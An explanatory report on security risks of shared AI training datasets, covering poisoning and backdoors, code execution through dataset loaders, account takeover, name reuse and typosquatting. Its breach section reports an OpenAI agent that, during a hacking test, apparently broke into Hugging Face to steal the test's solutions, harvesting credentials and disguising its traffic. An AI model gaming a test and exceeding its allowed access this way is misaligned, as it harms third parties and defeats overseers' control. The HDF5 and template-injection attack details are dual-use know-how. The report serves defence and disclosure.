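# Security risks of relying on shared public datasets for AI training

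## What shared training datasets are and how developers get them

A training dataset is a collection of examples from which a machine learning system learns its behaviour. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, the examples are mostly text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model trains on trillions of tokens of general text, much of it from the web. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on far smaller sets of questions and answers, conversations or ranked responses, so that it follows instructions or does a particular job.

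Few developers write or gather all of this material themselves, and many download datasets that other people have assembled. The person or group that assembles and publishes a dataset is its curator. A downstream developer is anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model on a dataset that someone else made. Curators and downstream developers rarely deal with each other directly. Curators publish their datasets on a dataset repository, a site that hosts datasets for download by name, and developers download them from there. The repository that AI developers use most belongs to the company Hugging Face. Sharing saves each developer the work of assembling its own data and lets researchers compare models on common material. The security risks arise because sharing also lets strangers influence what a model learns.

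### Kinds of shared dataset

A link-list dataset holds web addresses and accompanying text, and each user downloads the content at those addresses separately. LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models, consists of about five billion image addresses with captions. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) puts the total size of the images at several hundred terabytes, and gives storage costs, privacy and copyright as the reasons curators publish only the links. Developers typically download the images with a third-party tool and receive whatever the web servers return that day.

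A snapshot is a copy of a changing source, such as Wikipedia, that someone takes at one moment and then distributes. Developers who use the same snapshot get the same text, including any vandalism that was on a page when it was copied. Wikipedia's editors may repair the live article minutes later, but the snapshot will still contain the vandalism.

Most of the pretraining text in openly documented models comes from filtered web crawls. These usually come from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that a foundation of the same name has built up since 2007. The foundation published a new crawl every month from January to October 2026, each with 1.97 to 2.3 billion pages. Raw pages are full of menus, advertisements, gibberish and duplicates that harm a model's performance, so curators filter them out before training. Well-known datasets made this way include C4, RefinedWeb, Dolma and FineWeb,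 the last of which a team at Hugging Face released in 2024.

Datasets for fine-tuning are much smaller, and people often wrote or labelled them specifically for that use. HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, contains pairs of chatbot responses with a record of which one a human judge preferred. Increasingly, another model writes the examples. In June 2026, several popular datasets on Hugging Face had titles that named Anthropic's Claude models or the Chinese model GLM-5.1 as the source, and one of these datasets had 572,000 rows. Such titles are the uploaders' claims, and developers who use the datasets have little means of confirming which model wrote the text or what instructions it had. Established projects also use machine-written examples. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fine-tuning collection called Dolci that contains synthetic examples with long passages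 of step-by-step reasoning.

### From web page to model

Each piece of text in FineWeb passes through many parties. It begins as a page on a website, where the site's owner, or anyone the owner allows to post there, decides what the page contains. A very large number of people have this control. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) reports that the foundation collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains in two weeks, and that about 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to its archive. Common Crawl controls which pages its software fetches and when, but it depends on the sites for what the pages say.

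Common Crawl stores its archive on Amazon's cloud service, which remains the official source. In May 2026 the foundation also began placing copies on Hugging Face as an experiment (Common Crawl, *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available in a Hugging Face Storage Bucket*, 2026). A curator who starts from either copy trusts both Common Crawl and the host to provide the pages as the crawler found them.

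The curator then decides which pages to keep. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, started from 96 crawls. Their software extracted the main text of each page, dropped addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, and kept a page only if a language classifier gave it a score of at least 0.65 for English. Further rules removed repetitive and low-quality text, which left roughly 36 trillion tokens. Within each crawl, the software then grouped documents that were at least about 75% similar and kept one from each group at random. This cut the total to 20 trillion tokens, and final filters reduced it to 15 trillion.

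The FineWeb team chose among more than fifty candidate filters by experiment. They trained over 70 small models on differently processed versions of the data and compared the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. This is a sensible way to find text that makes a model more capable, but it doesn't check for tampering, and a well-written malicious page could pass every filter. Anyone who uses FineWeb trusts the curators' judgement and trusts that they followed the process they described. Penedo and colleagues published their code, so an outsider could in principle repeat the work, but that would mean processing 96 crawls again, which is the work developers avoid by downloading a finished dataset.

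The finished corpus goes to a repository such as Hugging Face, where FineWeb's address is "HuggingFaceFW/fineweb", the account name followed by the dataset name. The account holder can add, replace or delete files there at any time, while Hugging Face controls the servers and the rules for accounts. The site tracks changes as revisions, which are fixed versions of a dataset, each identified by a code computed from its contents and history. In mid-2025 the page for *fineweb-2*, a multilingual sequel to FineWeb, showed a revision with the short code a8a99b1, four recorded changes and a single contributor. A developer who asks for a particular revision gets that version even if the account holder has since published another. Hugging Face does not keep versions of files in the storage buckets that Common Crawl is trying out.

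Developers fetch a dataset with a loader, software that reads the dataset's files and settings and turns them into training examples. Sample code for FineWeb on Hugging Face gives the loader the account, the dataset's name and the portion wanted, but no revision, so the developer receives whatever the curators currently offer under that name. Developers also have to trust the loader's programmers, because the loader runs on the developers' own computers, often alongside passwords and unpublished work.

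Most developers train on a mixture of several datasets and decide how much of each to include. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the mixture for OLMo 2, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, drew seven types of text from three existing collections. Web pages came from DCLM and computer code from StarCoder. Dolma, the institute's own earlier corpus, supplied the rest, including scientific papers from the arXiv archive that Dolma had taken from RedPajama, another public dataset. A fault in RedPajama's copy of a paper could therefore have reached OLMo 2 through Dolma, even if nobody who assembled the OLMo 2 mixture had worked with RedPajama directly.

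Training is the final step, and the developer controls it. The examples shape the model, but it contains no record of which example caused which behaviour. Other companies may then fine-tune the model for their own products, and they inherit whatever it learned. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance written with other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that bad data can compromise these later models as well.

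### How many datasets there are, and who uses them

The supply of public datasets has grown quickly. Hugging Face had over 600,000 in December 2025, according to AI World's *From the bottom to the top* (2025), and one million by 12 May 2026, according to the same site's *Hugging Face reaches 1 million datasets on their platform* (2026). Hugging Face's own listing showed 1,059,710 in mid-June. About six weeks later, its documentation gave a round figure of 1.5 million without explaining the gap.

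These totals are a poor measure of how much developers rely on shared data. Robotics was the largest category in AI World's count for 2025, with 26,991 datasets compared with about 5,000 for text generation, yet a single text corpus can help train a model that millions of people use. Downloads are a better measure, and the June listing gave the following figures for four widely used datasets.

| Dataset | Contents | Rows | Downloads |
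|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Filtered English web text | 52.5 billion | 442,000 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational pages selected from FineWeb | 3.5 billion | 476,000 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems, from OpenAI | 17,600 | 901,000 |
| HH-RLHF | Pairs of responses with human preferences | 169,000 | 32,500 |

GSM8K, the smallest dataset, has the most downloads. It is also a standard test of mathematical ability, so many of those downloads were probably for testing models rather than training them. Size also limits who can download a full copy. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* announcement put the original release at 44 terabytes, and many users will download only a sample or the data from a single crawl. A download count therefore shows that a dataset is popular, but not which models were trained on it.

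Outsiders depend on developers' disclosures to know what data a model was trained on. A few projects publish everything. Ettinger and colleagues call such models "fully open" and include their own Olmo 3, Stanford's Marin and the Apertus family. The Olmo 3 team released the 5.9 trillion tokens of its main pretraining mixture, the smaller mixtures for later stages, the fine-tuning data and the processing code. Anyone can look up what the model was trained on and trace a suspicious passage to its source.

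Developers of open-weight models such as Qwen, Gemma and Llama 3 let anyone download the finished model but don't release the training data. Developers disclosed more about earlier models. Penedo and colleagues note, for example, that the first Llama model used C4 in its training mixture. They write that by 2024 developers often treated their curation methods as trade secrets.

Even less is public about the closed laboratories, which sell access to their models without releasing them. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was trained partly on filtered Common Crawl pages. Penedo and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have since run their own web crawls, which would reduce their dependence on Common Crawl but leave them exposed to the same websites. Outsiders cannot tell from such disclosures whether the companies' current models were also trained on FineWeb or similar datasets. The exposure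 is easiest to demonstrate for universities, smaller companies and open projects, and any claim about the largest commercial models involves some guesswork.

Fine-tuning data may be less secure than researchers sometimes assume. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, treat it as usually private and safe, and they limit their hypothetical attacker to the pretraining stage. That may be true of the big laboratories, but in their own experiment they fine-tuned models on the public HH-RLHF dataset, as many researchers do.

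### Poisoning, backdoors and hashes

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change how a model behaves. The attacker might want the model to give wrong answers on one subject, recommend a product, or write insecure code. A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Hu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trigger. A rare string of symbols works only if the attacker can place it where the model will read it. An ordinary string, such as a company's name in a file path, can appear in the victim's normal work without further action by the attacker.

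A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. If a curator publishes the hash of each file, a developer can compute the hash of the downloaded copy and compare the two. A match shows that the developer has the same file the curator hashed, but not whether that file was harmless.

### How a dataset differs from a software library

Programmers have long downloaded strangers' code from public sites in ready-made packages called software libraries, and attackers have long exploited that habit. Some of the defences, such as hashes and fixed versions, also work for datasets, but two properties of datasets make the problem harder.

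Shared datasets are harder to review than shared code, partly because of their size. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 80,000 years to finish FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. Programmers seldom read every line of a large library either, but the code's structure helps a determined team find and review the parts that matter. A web corpus has no such structure, and any of its billions of documents could be malicious. Carlini and colleagues observe that the field accepted unchecked data partly because models tolerate a lot of random error. Deliberate errors are more dangerous because an attacker can choose a few examples that all push the model the same way.

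The other property is the delay before a training example's effects appear. A programmer can run a library's functions immediately and compare the results with the documentation. A training example has no observable effect until a model has been trained on it, along with billions of others, and even then the effect may stay hidden. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on standard tests after pretraining, so a developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the poisoning. Repair is also slow. Replacing a faulty library can take minutes, but deleting a poisoned document from a dataset does not change the models already trained on it.

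### Where an attacker can intervene

An attacker can strike at four points on the path from web page to model. One is the loader, where the target is the developer's computer. If a dataset's files or settings can make the loader run hostile code, the attacker can steal or alter data on that computer before training begins, regardless of the quality of the examples.

Developers decide whom to trust by the account or name that a dataset is published under. Someone who obtains a curator's password or access key (a secret string that lets a program act for an account) can replace the files under a name that developers already use. Someone without either can publish files under a name close enough to a respected one for a hurried developer to accept it.

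An attack on the source content happens outside the repository. If the dataset is a list of links, the owner of a listed website can change an image long after the curator has recorded its address. If the dataset is a snapshot, the attacker has to alter the page before it is copied. In both cases, the curator's account remains secure and the published files are what the curator intended.

The training examples themselves change the model. An attacker can get poisoned examples into a dataset by stealing an account or altering a web page, but can also assemble a useful collection, mix in a small number of poisoned examples and publish it openly under their own account. A developer who downloads that collection receives unaltered files from their actual curator, and every hash matches.

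## How loading a dataset can run hostile code

Before a developer sees any rows of a dataset, the loader has to find the dataset's files, unpack them, recognise their format and convert their contents. For much of this work, it follows settings that the publisher supplied with the files. It also runs with the permissions of the person who started it, so it can usually open any file and contact any website that this person can. If a publisher finds a way to make the loader do more than read the dataset, those extra actions run with the same permissions.

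Hostile code in a dataset's loader may be able to read the developer's access keys, and an intruder could use a stolen key to alter the developer's own datasets. The loader runs as soon as the developer loads the dataset, even if they look at only ten rows and decide not to use it.

### Datasets that came with scripts

For years Hugging Face let publishers include a Python script with a dataset. The company's open-source library, *datasets*, used the script to fetch the original files and convert them into rows. This suited older research datasets, which came in many incompatible layouts. When a developer loaded the dataset, the library downloaded the script and ran it on the developer's machine, where it could do anything the developer could do.

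Hugging Face ran these scripts too, because its servers have to load each dataset to show a preview of its rows on the site. In an undated thread on Hugging Face's forum, *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, a staff member explained that the company had switched off the preview for datasets with scripts because "some people were abusing it". The staff member gave no details of the abuse, but advised publishers who wanted a preview to remove the script and use a format such as CSV (a plain-text table) or Parquet (a more compact table format).

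For users, the company changed the library to run a dataset's script only if the developer turned on a setting called trust_remote_code, which was off by default. This protected people who didn't know that a dataset contained code. It did less for developers who needed the data and could clear the error message by turning the setting on. To make an informed choice, they would have had to read the script, and read it again whenever the publisher changed it.

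Hugging Face ended the arrangement in 2025 by withdrawing the setting in version 4.0.0 of the library. The release notes list "Remove scripts altogether" among the breaking changes. Some users objected, including one who asked Hugging Face in August 2025 to keep the setting, arguing that having it off by default was a "nice balance". The objection has some force, because the removal also stopped developers from running scripts they had checked or written themselves.

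The change broke existing datasets. GAIA, a collection of test questions for AI assistants, depended on a script and would not load under the new version, as NelsonGc reported in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError* on the dataset's discussion page. A maintainer replied that they had no time to convert it and invited others to try. Another user then produced a Parquet version. GAIA's questions come with PDFs, images, tables and other attachments, and the library had no column type that could load this mix automatically, so the converted version kept a column of file paths that users could use to fetch the originals.

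Developers can still install older versions of the library, which run scripts for anyone who turns the setting on. The notes for 4.0.0 told Windows users to stay below version 4.0 for the time being because the new video decoding did not work on their system.

### The breach of July 2026

A year after Hugging Face removed scripts, an intruder used a dataset to break into the company. Hugging Face's servers automatically process uploaded datasets so that visitors can preview and search them. A stranger could therefore upload a hostile file and get a company server to open it.

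Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's dataset processing to run code on one of the processing machines. The intruder then gained access to the underlying server, collected credentials for the company's cloud services and clusters (groups of servers that work together), and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

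The first disclosure described both weaknesses as ways of running code and placed one of them in a "remote-code dataset loader", which sounded like the old scripts. On 27 July the company published a detailed timeline that described them differently. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduced its summary. One weakness let the intruder read files on the worker machine, including secret keys and the processing software's source code, but not run code. The other, in the handling of a dataset's settings, did let the intruder run code. Both affected the same loader, which took its instructions from the dataset's configuration.

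Hugging Face had already guarded against one misuse of those instructions. The security software company Elastic reports that the intruder first tried to make the loader fetch information from internal cloud addresses, but failed because the loader could contact only addresses on an approved list. The intruder then turned to files on the machine. The approved list covered remote addresses but not local files, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the timeline by the IT company noze.

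Once inside, the intruder benefited from mistakes that had little to do with datasets. One stolen credential gave administrator rights over several clusters because Hugging Face had misconfigured the account behind it. Several monitoring systems raised alerts, but noze reports that the company underrated their severity and did not connect them in time. Better access controls would have limited the damage even if the malicious dataset had still worked.

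Hugging Face could tell from the start that the intruder was an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task on its own, but not whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, as Elastic and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* both report. The company had been using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such work. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions, which it expected to find on the site. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials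 and learned that they had already been revoked. His account draws on a talk that OpenAI gave in August.

The attribution explains the motive, but a criminal with an account could have exploited the same weaknesses by uploading the same kind of dataset. Elastic notes that an agent can try many variations of an attack with little effort, so attackers are now more likely to examine obscure features of a loader than when a person had to test each one by hand.

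### What the intruder reached

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agent took between 9 and 13 July, some of them on other organisations' systems. The only customer content it found the agent had accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym. The agent also read records of searches on the dataset server. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on the site).

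According to noze's summary of the timeline, the agent read an internal database but did not write to it, and network records rule out bulk copying. The agent also obtained permission to change source code, but the company's review found no unauthorised changes, and its published software packages matched their expected hashes. This is probably the most important finding for downstream developers, because depending on which code the permission covered, an intruder might have used it to plant malicious code in software they install, without needing a malicious dataset.

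These are Hugging Face's own findings. No outside forensic team had confirmed them when noze wrote its summary, although the account of the motive agreed with OpenAI's. The agent had disguised much of its traffic, and a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found once they could decode the traffic. The company says it found no evidence of tampering, but that conclusion depends on how much of the agent's activity the investigators could recover.

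Hugging Face closed both routes, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened the rules on what could run in its clusters. It also advised users to replace their access keys and check their accounts for unusual activity. On 14 July, the day after the agent's last recorded action, users told Hugging Face that the preview service was down for every dataset they tried. Staff replied that the repair was taking time because they wanted the service back "for good". Staff did not give a cause, but the timing suggests that the outage was part of the clean-up.

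The company did not say in its disclosure whether copies of the library on developers' own machines had the same flaws. The flaw that ran code would have been dangerous on any machine. A flaw that only reads files does more harm on a public server, because the server sends the results back to the stranger who uploaded the dataset. On a developer's computer, the text stays there unless something else sends it out.

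### Formats and settings that give instructions

The weakness that exposed Hugging Face's files involved HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets. An HDF5 file can name another file as the source of some of its data, and software that opens the first file will then read that data from the second. A laboratory might use this to keep bulky measurements separate from their description. The intruder's files named private files on Hugging Face's server, and the server returned the contents of those files as if they were part of the dataset. Gerd Heber, who directs the organisation behind the format, the HDF Group, says in *When an HDF5 file points outside itself* (2026) that the uploaded files were valid and that the HDF5 software worked as documented.

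Hugging Face removed support for scripts from the *datasets* library in version 4.0.0 and added support for HDF5 in the next version, 4.1.0, announcing in the release notes that developers could load HDF5 datasets with one line of code. The breached server plausibly used this part of the public library, since both came from the same company and handled the same kinds of dataset. This is an inference, however, and the server may have used separate code to read HDF5 files.

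After a speaker at the Black Hat security conference referred to "the HDF5 vulnerability", the format's maintainers, The HDF Group, published a rebuttal titled *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability*. They pointed out that the feature had existed since 1998 and that updating HDF5 would not have prevented the breach. They blamed a service that opened strangers' files while it had access to its own secrets. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone without the necessary permissions tricks a program that legitimately has them into acting on their behalf.

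The HDF Group benefits from this interpretation, but the fix supports it. Heber reports that Hugging Face solved the problem by changing how its own software handled references to other files, without needing a new version of HDF5. The HDF Group does accept some responsibility, acknowledging that a feature designed for trusted scientific work now operates in public services that take uploads from anyone. It is developing a restricted mode for untrusted files that would refuse such references by default where appropriate.

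The other weakness involved a template, a piece of text with blanks that software fills in. Hugging Face's server used the template language Jinja2, which can also evaluate expressions while it fills the blanks. The intruder put an expression into a dataset's settings, and the server evaluated it as code. A dataset that contains no script can therefore still run code if the loader evaluates expressions in its settings.

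Removing scripts was still worthwhile. The feature ran the publisher's code by design, so attackers didn't need to find a flaw. Now they have to find a mistake in how the loader handles a format or setting, which Hugging Face can fix once for everyone who installs the update.

Such mistakes can occur in a growing number of places. A later version of Hugging Face's library could read HDF5 files piece by piece without downloading them first, and version 4.5.0 added a format called Lance. By version 5.0.0, the library's description listed CSV, JSON, Parquet and HDF5 among the supported formats. Each addition helps people whose data is already in that form, but it also brings features that someone has to examine before the loader can safely use them on strangers' files.

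Two more flaws in the library became public the week after the disclosure. OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes one that affects datasets made up of a folder of files and a list of their names. In versions up to 5.0.0, the library did not check that the listed files were inside the folder, so a crafted list could make it read other files on the developer's machine. NVD's *CVE-2026-66007 Detail*, the US government's record of the same flaw, adds that the library copies those files' contents into the dataset when the developer saves or uploads it. Someone who downloaded a crafted dataset, cleaned it up and published the result could have published one of their own private files with it. The flaw is rated medium severity, at 6.9 out of 10.

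The other flaw concerns the unpacking of compressed archives. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-65010* (2026), an attacker who already has access to a shared machine can redirect the unpacked files elsewhere on it. This matters for a university cluster with many users but much less for someone working alone on a laptop, and the severity score is only 4.4. Neither database entry links its flaw to the breach.

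### Evidence from shared models

Two recent studies examined code execution in shared models, not datasets, so their figures don't directly measure how many datasets are dangerous. They are still useful because people share models on many of the same sites and trust them in the same way. The trust_remote_code setting also still exists for models, so the studies give some idea of how an opt-in works in practice.

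Models are harder to separate from code than datasets are. A new model design may need calculations that standard software doesn't include, so its developers publish a program with it, and users who won't run that program would have to write their own version. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) used labels and file names to identify models with custom code on five hosting sites, including Hugging Face, and then analysed around 45,000 repositories. That is a small number compared with the 2.1 million models on Hugging Face alone, but it includes prominent models such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model.

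The researchers ran three automated tools over the code to find weaknesses and a fourth to find known malicious patterns. They tried to examine only code that could run while a model was loading, to avoid exaggerating the danger by counting unused files. They also read more than 600 discussions among developers. They found widespread reliance on unsafe defaults, protections that varied from site to site, and persistent confusion about what running remote code involves. Automated tools mostly flag careless programming, so these results are evidence of exposure rather than a count of attacks. People who post on forums are also more likely than others to have run into trouble. Still, the confusion suggests that many users turn the setting on without understanding the consequences, which supports Hugging Face's decision to abolish it for datasets.

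Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested whether a safer file format solves the problem. Some formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code as soon as software opens the file. Others, such as JSON, describe the model as structured text, which many people assume makes them safe. The researchers examined software that advertised secure loading of complete models and found six previously unknown flaws that each let a crafted model run any code the attacker chose. Some of the flaws were in a feature that Keras, a popular toolkit for building models, calls "safe mode". Their survey also found that such names and the accompanying documentation led users to trust the settings more than they should have.

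This result applies only partly to datasets. A table of text only has to contain values, so it gives an attacker fewer opportunities than a model file, which has to contain instructions for rebuilding a working program. HDF5 falls between the two because its files contain values but can also link to other files.

### Safer ways to load a dataset

The simplest precaution is to choose datasets in plain formats such as CSV or Parquet and to refuse any that need a script. That isn't always possible, as the trouble with GAIA's attachments showed, and some scientific data will still come in HDF5. The HDF Group's *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* recommends that services that have to accept HDF5 reject references to outside files unless the work requires them. Software can list such references without following them, and can restrict any it follows to approved folders. The HDF Group recommends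 similar limits for the plug-ins that a file can cause the reading software to load. Updates are still necessary with plain formats, since the flaw in folder-based datasets could be exploited with only a list of file names.

Isolation protects even against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. A developer can first load an unfamiliar dataset in a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one) that can access only the dataset's folder. The virtual machine needs a network connection only until the download is complete. The developer can then convert the data to a plain format there and copy only the converted files to the training machine. This leaves hostile settings and scripts behind, but any poisoned examples will survive the conversion.

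The isolation has to be strict. Hugging Face's loader ran inside a container, a lighter way of separating programs that share a server, but the agent still got from the container to the server and then to other clusters, partly because containers could contact an internal service that issues cloud credentials. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked that access across the cluster after the breach.

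Keeping credentials off the loading machine limits the damage if isolation fails. The file-reading weakness was so harmful to Hugging Face because the worker's keys were stored where the loader could read them. Individual developers can usually avoid keeping a key on the loading machine, since most public datasets don't require one to download. If a dataset requires a key, the developer can download the files on one machine and load them on another that has never had the key.

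Organisations that load many datasets can also monitor the loader for unusual behaviour. Elastic recommends raising an alert if the loader opens a command line, starts a download program or searches for credentials, none of which is normal when reading a table. Elastic sells tools for this, but its advice is sound, because hostile code that enters through a dataset runs under the loader's own identity, and a monitoring system that treats everything the loader does as safe will miss it.

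## Taking over or imitating a dataset's page

An attacker who controls the page that developers download a dataset from can change what they get without finding a flaw in the loader. The attacker can take over the existing page with a stolen access key or an account name that a curator has given up, or set up a convincing copy under another name. The website or research group behind the original data may not notice.

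Most of the documented cases involve models. Hugging Face hosts models and datasets under the same accounts, so the weaknesses largely apply to datasets too. However, there appears to be no public report of an attacker taking over an established dataset in any of these ways. The breach of July 2026 began with a malicious dataset, but the intruder did not need to take over or imitate anyone's page.

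The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. Security companies find malicious models by looking for code that steals passwords or contacts a suspicious server. That search would miss an attacker who rewrites a few hundred answers in a table of text, because the change adds no code.

### Leaked access keys

Developers sometimes write an access key into a program so that it can upload or download files, then publish the program with the key still in it. Anyone who finds the key can use it until the owner cancels it.

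In November 2023 researchers at the security company Lasso Security searched for such keys in public files on Hugging Face and on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes how they looked for strings in the format of a Hugging Face key and checked each one with a Hugging Face service that returns the key's owner, the owner's organisations and the key's permissions. They found 1,681 working keys, which gave them access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. The keys of 655 users had permission to write, and 77 of those could change an organisation's repositories.

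The researchers could have altered 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month, because their keys gave them write access. Lanyado does not name these datasets or report any change to them. To prove that they could write to a major account, the researchers created a model repository called "test" in Meta's account for its Llama models.

These figures are three years old and cover only keys that anyone could find by searching two sites, but they do show how easily a large organisation can be exposed. An attacker needs a key from only one member with permission to write. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, an organisation can give many members that permission, whereas only the owner can change an individual's repository.

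If an attacker took over a curator's account and altered a dataset, a downstream developer would see nothing unusual. The files would still be at the usual address, under the same account. The dataset's history would show a new revision, but curators also publish revisions to correct mistakes or add data. A developer who noticed the revision would have to compare the rows with an earlier copy or ask the curator. The curator could spot the problem more easily because they know which changes they made.

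Many of the affected organisations cancelled their keys on the day Lasso told them. Hugging Face had already withdrawn an older type of key that belonged to a whole organisation, but Lasso found that these keys could still download private models, though not write. Hugging Face blocked these downloads after Lasso's report.

Lanyado complained that Hugging Face took no active steps to protect users whose keys had leaked, and urged it to search continually for exposed keys and cancel them or warn their owners. Vumetric's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens offered full access to Meta's Llama 2* (2023), a summary from the same day, reports that Hugging Face did run a tool that alerted users to exposed keys. An alert helps, but the key keeps working until its owner cancels it.

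### Reused account names

When a curator renames an account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old address to the new one so that existing programs keep working. The redirect lasts only until someone else registers the old name. Legit Security calls the resulting attack "AIJacking" in *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted* (2023). Its researchers renamed one of their own accounts, confirmed that the site redirected requests, and found that anyone could register the old name.

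To find real accounts in the same position, Legit Security collected names from old copies of Hugging Face's pages in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, and checked which ones now redirected. It found tens of vulnerable accounts and suspected there were many more, because the archive was incomplete. One of those it found was "sberbank-ai", the former name of "ai-forever", whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. Legit Security took over the old name to show that the attack worked.

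Hugging Face told Legit Security that it already guarded against this by automatically retiring the old names of the most popular models and datasets, according to The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking*. This missed "sberbank-ai", which Hugging Face blocked by hand after the report. Less popular names apparently stayed unprotected unless staff blocked them by hand too, and a specialist dataset with a few hundred users could easily fall into that group.

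Two years later, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the problem remained. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes two cases. If a curator deletes an account, requests for its files fail until someone else registers the name and uploads replacements. A developer whose program breaks and then starts working again has reason to be suspicious. If the curator transfers the files to another account before deleting the old one, requests are redirected and programs keep running. When a stranger registers the old name, those programs start receiving the stranger's files without any interruption.

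The Unit 42 researchers found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names anyone could register. The model catalogues of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services also listed some models whose owners had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the vacant names, uploaded a model containing hidden code, and gained access to the machine that ran it. A customer could have chosen that model from the cloud company's catalogue without visiting Hugging Face.

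Both companies demonstrated the attack only on models. Legit Security states that the same technique works on datasets, which is plausible because anyone who controls an account can publish either. Unit 42's models ran code as soon as the cloud services deployed them, but an attacker who published a plain table of text would have to influence a model through its training examples.

Before a takeover, the redirect is a useful warning that the curator has moved, and the developer can then put the new address in the program. After a takeover, the redirect stops and the old address leads to a different account, probably one with a short history. A program that requests a fixed revision should then fail, because the new owner's files don't match it. Legit Security reports that Hugging Face officially recommends requesting a fixed revision.

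After receiving Unit 42's report in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners had disappeared and blocking customers from deploying them. Saraf and Balassiano also told Hugging Face, but wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed. Hugging Face's documentation covers who may rename or transfer a repository but has no rule on who may take the old name. Accounts that are merely inactive are safer because, according to a reply in the company forum thread *Claiming inactive username*, Hugging Face does not remove them or transfer their names.

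### A script that asks for a dataset by name

Suppose a university group publishes 20,000 customer-service conversations under the address "northfield/support-chats". On the first day of each month, a company fine-tunes its chatbot on a fresh download. The company's training script gives the loader that address but no revision.

In March the group joins a larger institute and renames its account "northfield-institute". Hugging Face redirects the company's request in April, so the run works as usual and nobody at the company learns that the group has moved.

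Later in April, a stranger registers the vacant name "northfield" and uploads a dataset called "support-chats". It contains the original conversations, except that in 200 of them the assistant now sends customers with billing problems to a fraudulent website. On 1 May the script makes the same request as before. The redirect no longer applies, so the loader downloads the stranger's files. They have the expected columns and 20,000 rows, and training begins without an error.

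The company's records for April and May show the same script, dataset name and number of rows. Only the dataset's revision and contents changed, and the script recorded neither, so the company has no reason to check whether 200 conversations are enough to change the chatbot's behaviour.

A thief with the group's access key could achieve the same result without waiting for the group to move. There would be no redirect to notice, and even a careful developer who looked up the account would find the real curators.

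### Imitation pages

Imitators create a separate page that resembles the original and rely on developers choosing it by mistake. Security researchers call this typosquatting when the imitator registers a name very similar to a known one, often with a small change in spelling. The rest of the page is easy to copy. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* gives a single command that duplicates a repository, and one of its examples copies a dataset from OpenAI. People have good reasons to make copies, such as keeping a version they can edit, so a duplicate is not suspicious in itself. A copy made with that command loses the original's history, which can help a developer tell the two apart, but the documentation also explains how to make a copy that keeps the history.

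Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on imitation datasets in *Exploring Typo Squatting Threats in the Hugging Face Ecosystem*. They compared the names of 219,812 datasets with those of the top 100 trending datasets and found 625 cases of typosquatting. From a sample, they estimated that 42.2% of these, or about 260 datasets, showed signs of deliberate impersonation. They also found 1,574 suspect models, of which 10.4% had suspicious or harmful characteristics. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that imitation datasets are more dangerous than imitation models.

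These figures show that people deliberately imitate datasets, but not that they poison them. Some imitators may only want attention. The comparison covered only the 100 trending datasets, so it would have missed copies of less prominent ones, including many that specialists rely on. Li and colleagues reported the suspicious pages to Hugging Face.

In May 2026 an account called "Open-OSS" published a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The security company HiddenLayer found it on 7 May and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real documentation, but added an instruction to run a file that came with the model. On Windows computers, that file displayed fake training output and then downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions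 and cryptocurrency wallets.

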